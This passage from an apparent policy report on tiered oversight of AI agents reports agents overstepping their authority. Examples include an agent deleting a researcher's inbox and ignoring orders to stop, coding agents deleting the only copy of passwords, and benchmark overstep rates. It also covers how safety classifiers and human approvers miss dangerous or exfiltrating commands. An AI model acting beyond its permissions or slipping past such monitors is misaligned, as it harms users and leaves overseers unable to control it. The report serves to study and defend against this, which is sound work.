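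### How often agents take irreversible actions

The work this creates for the clerk depends on how many calls fall in the higher tiers. The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents had made through its public interface. Its AI model, Claude, then used the surrounding context to rate each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

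Claude judged only 0.8 percent of the calls, about 8,000, to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude also found that 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. The 73 percent figure is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

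People were less involved in complex tasks. Claude classified 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

To compare risk with autonomy, Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Most groups had low risk, while autonomy varied widely. For example, agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while those that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. The riskiest of those was inserting hidden code to steal access keys, at 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

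At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would need eight approvals, which suggests that a company could review every irreversible call without much work. But nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, and an agent that pays bills will surely have a higher share of irreversible calls. The sample also over-represents long jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits. Anthropic looked at each call separately, so it couldn't see the combined effect of a series of harmless-looking calls.

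The averages may also hide severe cases, as they would in ARC. Agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, although Hsu and colleagues rank moving funds among the most consequential actions. Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real.

### Cost, agreement and evidence

| Scheme | What it classes | Cost | Agreement between raters | Basis for the cut-offs |
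|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whole agent | One form per agent, again after each major change | No figure | Existing governance frameworks |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whole agent | One review per agent | No figure | Judgement at one company |
| Hsu and colleagues | Kind of action | Low for a bank's own statement, higher for outside tests | No figure | Expert proposal |
| Younesi | Call | Rules for 20 tools | No figure | Judgement, fixed before a small test |
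| Owiredu-Ashley | Call | Labels for 24 tools, under $15 to run the whole study | 0.91 among three AI judges | Reasoning about effects |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Call | Labels for 536 tools, with extra rules for 40 | 75 of 148 ratings matched | Reasoning, with recovery tests on a few tools |

Classifying calls takes more work at the start, because someone has to write rules for every tool. Someone also has to update the rules when the tools change, but an ordinary program can apply them to each call with almost no computation.

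The figure of 0.91 is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It is impressive, but it makes the scale look somewhat more reliable than it is. Of the 188 runs the judges graded, 173 were either harmless or at L4, so the judges rarely had to make fine distinctions. All three judges also graded every L6 chain as L4, because they saw the worst single action and missed the escalation.

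Waghmare and Sufi's figure is less encouraging. When Sufi reviewed a sample of tools from their registry, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, about half ended up in a different class. The new rating was higher in 67 of the 73 disagreements. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who could restore the earlier state or whether outsiders might have seen the change.

People also disagree about the decision the classes are meant to support. In Pochampally's study, three computer science students judged whether an agent should act or hold back in 156 situations, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.54. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked which of 56 agent actions called for an intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three.

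An AI classifier can classify the same action differently from one run to the next. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, looks for test cases that its classifier allows six times out of ten and blocks the other four. It usually traces the inconsistency to a vague policy or prompt, which it can then clarify.

There is little evidence that the cut-offs are in the right places. When Younesi removed the risk information from the system that decides which steps to hand over, the system completed just as many tasks. The rate of wrong actions in R2 or above rose from 3.8 to 5.8 percent, but the difference was only one step out of 52.

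Waghmare and Sufi came closer to a real test by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent under different approval rules. They counted how often each rule would have interrupted 1,209 ordinary runs and how many of 29 harmful actions from successful attacks it would have stopped for approval.

| When the agent must ask | Interruptions in ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval |
|---|---|---|
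| Before high-severity calls only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any call that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| According to Waghmare and Sufi's classes, adjusted for what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Asking only about high-severity calls avoided 43 percent of the interruptions but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. The most successful rule treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. It beats the middle rule only because it counts web page visits as a possible way to leak data. The replay also used only one AI model, and real agents might behave differently after an interruption. Still, it suggests that a call's arguments aren't always enough to classify it, because the same web request may be harmless before the agent opens the supplier list and harmful afterwards.

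None of these cut-offs is based on recorded losses, whereas aviation's limits started from accident rates. The company can gather some evidence before it relies on its tiers. It could ask two clerks to classify the same fifty calls separately and rewrite the rules wherever they disagree. It could also change a test supplier's bank details and time how long a clerk takes to notice and restore them.

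## Official rules that tie AI oversight to impact

Private companies can set these tiers more or less as they like, but a Canadian federal department that uses software to help decide who gets a benefit or a permit must score the system's impact. The score determines whether a person has to make the final decision. This is the closest working example of a government limiting a machine's autonomy by consequence class. Rules in the European Union, Singapore and the United States connect impact to oversight more loosely, and US bank regulators left AI agents out of their main guidance on models.

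### Canada's scored assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department first completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored sets the system's impact level.

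| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Outside review | Public notice | Who decides | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
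| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

These requirements come from the directive's 2023 text, which the government updated in 2025. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) proposed amendments that kept the line between levels II and III but added that people should be able to override decisions at the lower levels and that an assistant deputy minister should approve systems at those levels.

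The directive sets both the evidence required and the system's authority according to impact level. Moving from level II to level III removes the system's power to decide alone, while moving from level III to level IV mostly adds evidence requirements and a more senior approval. Expert review cannot restore the power to decide alone, whereas a nuclear regulator will let machinery act alone if the proof is good enough.

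In this scoring, questions about the data a system uses are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for its impact on people. A system that got the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere would score 31 percent and be placed in level II. A real system would surely score points elsewhere too, but adding scores together can still dilute a severe one, which can't happen under NIST's rule of using the highest rating.

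Safeguards can also lower the level. If $R$ is the risk score and $M$ the mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77, the final score is

$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a system that assesses disability claims has 95 risk points, or 56 percent, which puts it in level III. If the department earns at least 62 mitigation points for measures such as consultations, audit trails and privacy protection, the score drops to about 81 points, or 48 percent. That puts the system in level II, where it may decide claims alone. The US Department of Energy mostly refuses to let mitigation lower a system's level like this. Canada at least caps the reduction, so a level IV system can't drop below level III this way, and the measures the directive then requires at each level don't lower it further.

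The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. A Canadian department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option, so ignorance can lower the impact level. For US nuclear operators, gaps in the risk model lead to stricter treatment. Canadian departments do have to repeat the assessment before launch, which gives them a chance to fill in missing answers.

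The department scores its own system, then publishes the result. From level II upward, outside experts check the answers and confirm the level before they review anything else, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department chooses these experts and may pay them, though they must disclose conflicts of interest. No outside expert has to check a level I score, so a level III system wrongly scored as level I would not get the review most likely to catch the mistake. The US nuclear safety board heard a similar complaint about facilities that the quick screen puts below category 3.

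A department needs a new assessment if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of people or uses it for another service. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it doesn't need one for security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that leaves the system's functioning much the same. An agent would probably need a new assessment whenever its vendor switched it to a more capable model, which could happen several times a year.

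Some critics want Canada to borrow more from safety regulation. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the advocacy group AIGS Canada, asks for mandatory safety cases and for safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A questionnaire with fixed answers can't really replace a safety case.

### Canada's advice on agents

Much of an office agent's work, such as sending an email to an inbox based on keywords, is outside the directive because it isn't an administrative decision. In May 2026 the Government of Canada published separate advice for departments, the *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which covers single actions as well as whole systems.

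The guide recommends that agents should only read and draft by default. A person should confirm any action that changes a system's state, such as sending, approving, spending or updating a record. An action is exempt only if its expected impact is "demonstrably low" and it is trivial to reverse. If the payment agent changes a supplier's account number, the change is easy to reverse, but the company would struggle to show that a wrong number has little impact, since the next payment would go to the wrong account. Under this rule, a clerk should confirm the change beforehand rather than just hear about it afterward.

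For actions that nobody can fully undo, the government says departments should offer previews and approvals, and lawyers should identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate. It also wants a log that the agent can't alter and a stop mechanism outside the agent. It advises departments to budget for human reviewers and plan for their fatigue.

One of its case studies shows how a permission can allow more than its label suggests. A customer service agent is only supposed to draft replies and route cases, but the ticketing system automatically closes a ticket after certain replies or routing steps. When demand surges, the agent starts closing cases, and some people get incomplete service. The recommended design pauses the agent if it triggers a closure and gives staff a tested way to reopen the ticket. Departments should also reassess the risks whenever an agent's tools, data sources, permissions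 or scope change.

### The EU AI Act and intended use

The EU's AI Act binds companies as well as governments. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Its high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, and listed uses in areas like hiring, education and credit scoring. Chatbots and some other systems mainly have to be disclosed as AI, and few rules apply to most of the rest.

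The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, decides which category applies, and national authorities can challenge that decision. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses conformity itself.

Article 14 adds a duty of human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act therefore grades mostly evidence.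 It removes authority completely for banned practices, but a high-risk system may still make final decisions that a Canadian level III system may not. (EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions about people.)

The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Council and the European Parliament entered negotiations proposing the same new dates, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council has since approved the final amendments, which revise the deadlines and add a prohibited practice, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the amendments keep the dates both sides proposed, no provider would have to meet the Article 14 duty until 2 December 2027.

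The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is a separate watchdog for the EU's own institutions. In a checklist on automated decisions, EDPS (2026) recommends formal, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter oversight where the risk is lower.

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well for a program that only ranks job applicants, but poorly for a general agent, because the customer chooses the use later. For example, the payment agent's work of paying suppliers isn't on the Act's high-risk list, even at $2 million a payment, because the list is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's cash. If a manager asks the same agent to pick the best five of forty job applications, the agent now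 has a high-risk use, because hiring is on the list.

The Act anticipates this by placing the provider's duties on a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The manager's request could in principle make the company responsible for documentation and conformity checks on a system it didn't build, though the company may not know about the request. The vendor can protect itself by ruling out hiring in its instructions, but the agent could still read the applications.

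Classification was difficult even before general agents became common. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organization, tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under the draft Act. It rated 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and couldn't classify the other 40 percent. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, whereas the Commission had assumed 5 to 15 percent.

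That result no longer holds, because legislators later changed the text. They exempted some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. This spares trivial tools, but it also gives providers another judgement to make, whether their own systems qualify, and they have an interest in the answer. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples.

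### Singapore and NIST

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. The authority updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

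An organization that follows Singapore's framework considers how much error the task can tolerate, which data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change anything and whether anyone could reverse the change. It then limits the agent's tools and decides when a person must give approval, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion. These steps mainly grade the agent's authority. The organization makes these judgements itself, without a scored scale like Canada's, so two companies could require approval at different points for the same payment agent. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

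In the United States, NIST has concentrated on security. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents, and in February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization. If an agent has its own identity, a company can give it narrower permissions than those of the clerk it works for and trace each payment it makes. This makes limits on the agent's authority easier to enforce but doesn't determine what they should be.

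In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. This would tie controls more closely to consequence, because federal agencies already choose controls from that catalogue according to a system's FIPS 199 impact rating. An agent in a high-impact system would therefore be subject to demanding controls even if it only drafted emails.

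### US banks

In April 2026, three US bank regulators jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. Under the guidance, banks should judge a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on it. More material models warrant more rigorous testing, validation and oversight, which is nearly what safety regulators mean by graded evidence. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list the model, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. Watching for such conditions would be useful in any tier system, since a low classification can become wrong over time.

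But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-moving. It also excludes rule-based software, so it would cover neither the payment agent nor a simple program that checks the agent's payments against an approved list. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for such tools under their general risk management. The guidance is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

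At the time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, one of several further measures under consideration (OCC, 2026). By June, regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, then gave their examiners a set of questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

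A framework that the OCC (2026) wrote for its own examiners in the autumn goes furthest toward grading agents by consequence. It suggests that higher-consequence uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and more independent validation. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could pose a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

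The OCC also suggests that the degree of human oversight may influence an agent's risk class, so a bank could cite a clerk's approval as a reason for a lower class. The framework mostly uses "could" and "may" because it is meant to guide examiners' judgement and doesn't set a fixed limit on what an agent may do.

### When an agent's use changes

| Rule | Force | What it grades | Who assigns the class | If the use changes |
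|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Binding on federal departments | Evidence and authority | The department, with outside review from level II | The department does a new assessment |
| Canada's agent guide | Advice | Mainly authority | The department | The department reassesses when tools, data, permissions or scope change |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties delayed | Mainly evidence | The provider | A company that makes the use high-risk takes on the provider's duties |
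| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Mainly authority | The organization that deploys the agent | The organization relies on continued testing and monitoring |
| NIST's planned overlays | In development | Security controls | The agency that owns the system | The agency reviews its rating and controls |
| SR 26-2 | Not enforceable, and excludes agents | Evidence | The bank | The bank considers further analysis and reviews its controls |

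A department will notice if it moves a system from processing permits to processing benefits. But a general agent's use can change with its next request, and nobody will complete a 106-question assessment each time. Canada's agent guide has a more practical trigger for reviewing the risks again: the addition of a tool or permission. Adding one is a deliberate step, so someone can delay it until the review is done. But an agent that already has access to a mailbox and shared files can start screening job applicants without any new tool or permission.

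## What enforces each permission tier

Something has to enforce a permission tier, and an instruction to the agent is a weak way to do it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and it didn't stop when she told it to. A company that merely tells its payment agent to ask a clerk about large transfers is relying on the same kind of instruction.

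### How often agents overstep without a gate

AuthorizationBench, a test released in October 2026, measures how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing stops them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the test's 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In one task, a user asks why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code there has overstepped, even if it finds the right fix.

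The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the model and the software around it. (This figure is unrelated to the 19.51 percent in *SNARE* (2026), a separate test of coding agents.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that users can expect an agent to overstep in one in five delegated tasks. That seems too strong, because they built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The rate on routine invoices could be far lower. But the test counts only the oversteps that its designers listed in advance, so it may miss others.

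In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would do direct harm, agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs with harm and 20.8 percent without. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so a company can't count on its agent to be much more careful with a payment than with a draft email. More reasoning didn't help either. Agents overstepped in 19.3 percent of runs at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort.

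Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user, unlike real people, refused every proposal that went beyond the task.

DelegationBench tests whether AI models ask at the right moments. Pochampally showed ten models the same 156 situations that the three students had judged, each with a proposed action, and asked whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Many situations came in pairs meant to differ in one feature. Every model chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. But about half of the pairs on reversibility and stakes also changed something else, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

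Pochampally then gave the models 48 of these situations as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked permission less often than when it had only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. The cause is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways, including that the models now had to work out the action themselves. Still, a model's cautious judgments of proposed actions are poor evidence of how it will behave as an agent with a payment tool.

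Clear rules help a good deal. When the right decision followed from a written policy, the three models that Pochampally tested scored between 97.3 and 100 percent, and their few errors were all unnecessary questions. "Ask before any payment over $2,000" is therefore a much better instruction than "ask about important payments". But the test cases were short and simple, and a rule, unlike a gate, doesn't stop an agent that fails to follow it.

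The software around the model also affects how often an agent oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests of coding agents with permission gates turned off. In one test, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of passwords, and an overeager agent deletes both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but in only 1.1 percent inside OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. Asking didn't obviously reduce task completion. Across three models tested in both, OpenHands completed about 75 percent of tasks and Claude Code about 70 percent, though the comparison excludes OpenHands runs that timed out.

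In 76 paired tasks, removing an explicit statement of what the agent may touch raised one model's rate from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. In a larger and more varied set of tasks, the effect for the same model was only 2.6 percentage points, so it is hard to know how much such a statement would help in a finance office.

### Four kinds of gate

| Gate | What stops the action | Main cost | In accounts payable |
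|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld permission | The agent has no tool or credential for it | The agent can't act even when it would be right to | The agent has no access to the setting for its own payment limit |
| Sandbox | The agent works in an isolated environment | Someone must configure each new capability | The agent tries a bulk edit on a copy of the supplier database |
| Human approval | A person refuses it | The person's time and attention | A clerk checks each $12,000 payment |
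| Automated review | A program or another AI model refuses it | Mistakes, at a rate that someone has to measure | A program checks each payee against an approved list |

Withholding a permission prevents a bad action even if nobody recognizes it as bad at the time. This suits actions the agent never needs, but if the company withholds permissions the agent needs to do its job, it gets no benefit from the agent.

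A sandbox lets the agent work freely, but only inside an isolated environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because anything that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent can prepare a payment in a sandbox but can't make the payment there, because it has to reach the bank. The agent can also try an action on a copy in the sandbox, so that a clerk can see the effect before approving the real action.

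Most of an agent's useful but risky actions therefore depend on a person or a program to tell good requests from bad. The best-documented such program is auto mode in Claude Code.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Some got tired of them and turned the checks off altogether. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, sorts actions into three tiers instead:

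- **Tier 1:** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run freely. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any code.
- **Tier 2:** Edits to files inside the current project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
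- **Tier 3:** Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow the action. This includes system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The tiers correspond fairly closely to how reversible an action is and how far its effects reach. Only Tier 3 has a gate that can be wrong about a particular action.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, the second stage reasons step by step and may allow the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision and stops outsiders from addressing it through a planted document. It also means the classifier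 sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and turn to a person.

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its own staff, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

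| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Attempts to send data out missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", amounts to about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. This may be a good trade for routine coding, where a false alarm interrupts the work and an engineer can often repair a mistake, but it looks like a bad one for an instant transfer. A company could vary the checks by consequence class, using only the stricter first stage for the highest tier. Irreversible actions made up less than 1 percent of the calls in Anthropic's earlier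 sample, so the extra false alarms would probably be bearable.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Better consequence classes wouldn't fix this, because the mistake is about what the user permitted. It is easier to avoid in accounts payable, where a program can check for a signed purchase order, which is much stronger evidence of consent than a manager's message to "sort out" a supplier's account.

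By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To carry out such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This works like a forbidden tier, except that the classifier still has to recognize the action. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, it missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Withholding the bank credential from the payment agent blocks its access without relying on a classifier to recognize the action.

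### How well people review

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to the classifier.

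| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The classifier's rate stayed flat over a session, but the testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

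These figures also show how little a tired or inattentive person adds to a decent automated check. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers added little mainly because they caught so few commands, and only slightly because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier. If the two had missed commands independently, about 100 would have got past both, compared with the actual 110.

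The test was artificial in ways that could have affected the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer whose company's database was at risk might check more carefully. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

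Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on). The advice is easier to defend if the person has only a few decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections surely reflect taste more than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A clerk might likewise do better with one list of the day's payments, with any changed account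 numbers at the top, than with forty pop-ups.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. The published tests cover only Claude Code, but many users of the other apps aren't programmers.

### Rules that people write for themselves

People can set rules in advance instead of constantly approving actions. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had assigned. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

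One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model reviewed each action and passed the doubtful ones to the person. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
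| AI model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between them and the people who approved every action was still statistically significant, but the difference between them and AI review was not.

Participants who wrote rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among participants who decided on every action. Yan's design can't show why. Perhaps people relaxed because they had already written rules, or perhaps those who would have refused had chosen "never" and so didn't see the request. Participants reported high control under all three methods, which suggests that feeling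 in control is a poor guide to how well people are protected.

The AI reviewer did better than its row suggests. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the person, who then approved 46 percent of them. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

Not every approval was a mistake, because users can decide that they want something they didn't originally ask for. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and the call seems harmless. Yan's blocking rates therefore aren't comparable with Anthropic's, which concern clearly dangerous commands. The participants also had no real money or data at stake, and the four categories may have been too broad for firm rules.

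But coarseness doesn't explain the choices about private information. Every such action in the test was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what would come up that day, but a company usually knows which actions its payment agent will never need. It can forbid those actions and use "ask" only for decisions that depend on the case.

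### When only a preventive limit will do

Some losses are too large to leave to a reviewer who is right most of the time. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) offer a proof that detection and repair can't be enough if such a loss is irreversible. They use expected shortfall, which at a level of $\tau = 0.99$ is the average loss over the worst 1 percent of episodes. An episode is one bounded piece of work by the agent.

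Suppose an episode has a probability $p$ of an irreversible catastrophe that costs at least $\theta$. If the firm does nothing to prevent such catastrophes, then

$$ES_{\tau} \geq \theta \times \min\left\{1, \frac{p}{1-\tau}\right\}$$

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, $\theta$ is $50,000 and $p$ is about 0.0059. Catastrophes then make up about 59 percent of the worst 1 percent of episodes, so the average loss in that group is at least $29,708, while the firm can tolerate only $2,500. The simulated loss is even higher, at $147,979, because many catastrophes cost more than the minimum. All these numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on real agents.

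The proof assumes that losses add up in a simple way, that review and repair can shrink recoverable losses as far as the firm likes, and that the firm measures its risk by expected shortfall over a fixed set of scenarios. Expected shortfall matters here because a firm that looked only at the loss it exceeds in 1 percent of episodes would overlook a catastrophe that happens in 0.59 percent of them.

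The conclusion that review isn't enough follows almost directly from the assumption that review can't stop a catastrophic action at all. That assumption is reasonable for a monitor that notices an instant transfer a second after it has gone through, but wrong for a clerk or classifier that checks the transfer beforehand.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review blocks a catastrophic action with probability $q$, the bound shrinks by a factor of $1-q$. Applying the same factor to the simulated loss shows how good the reviewer would have to be:

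$$(1-q) \times 147{,}979 \leq 2{,}500 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \geq 0.983$$

Auto mode caught 83 percent of real overeager actions and 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the August study, and the testers caught 13.6 percent. None of these rates would be enough, so the conclusion holds in this example even without the decisive assumption. Without that assumption, though, the conclusion depends on the numbers, and a firm that could tolerate $25,000 would need a catch rate of only about 83 percent.

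Two checks together could also bring the firm within its limit. If each caught 89 percent and they failed independently, together they would catch 98.8 percent, which is just enough. If a tenth of their misses had a shared cause, the figure would drop to about 97.9 percent and the firm would exceed its limit again.

Nagaraj and Lee also define prevention broadly enough to include a confirmation step or a mandatory delay before settlement, because these change the action itself and leave time to step in. By that definition, a one-day hold on payments is preventive, as long as someone looks at the payments during the day. Their argument therefore leaves more room for review than it first appears to, but it does rule out relying on monitoring after an irreversible action has taken effect.

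Most of the examples of good practice limit what an agent is able to do. Trading firms enforce a maximum order size at the exchange gateway, so a trading agent can't send a larger order. Operators take away a coding agent's credentials for live databases, and companies remove customer service agents' ability to make payments.

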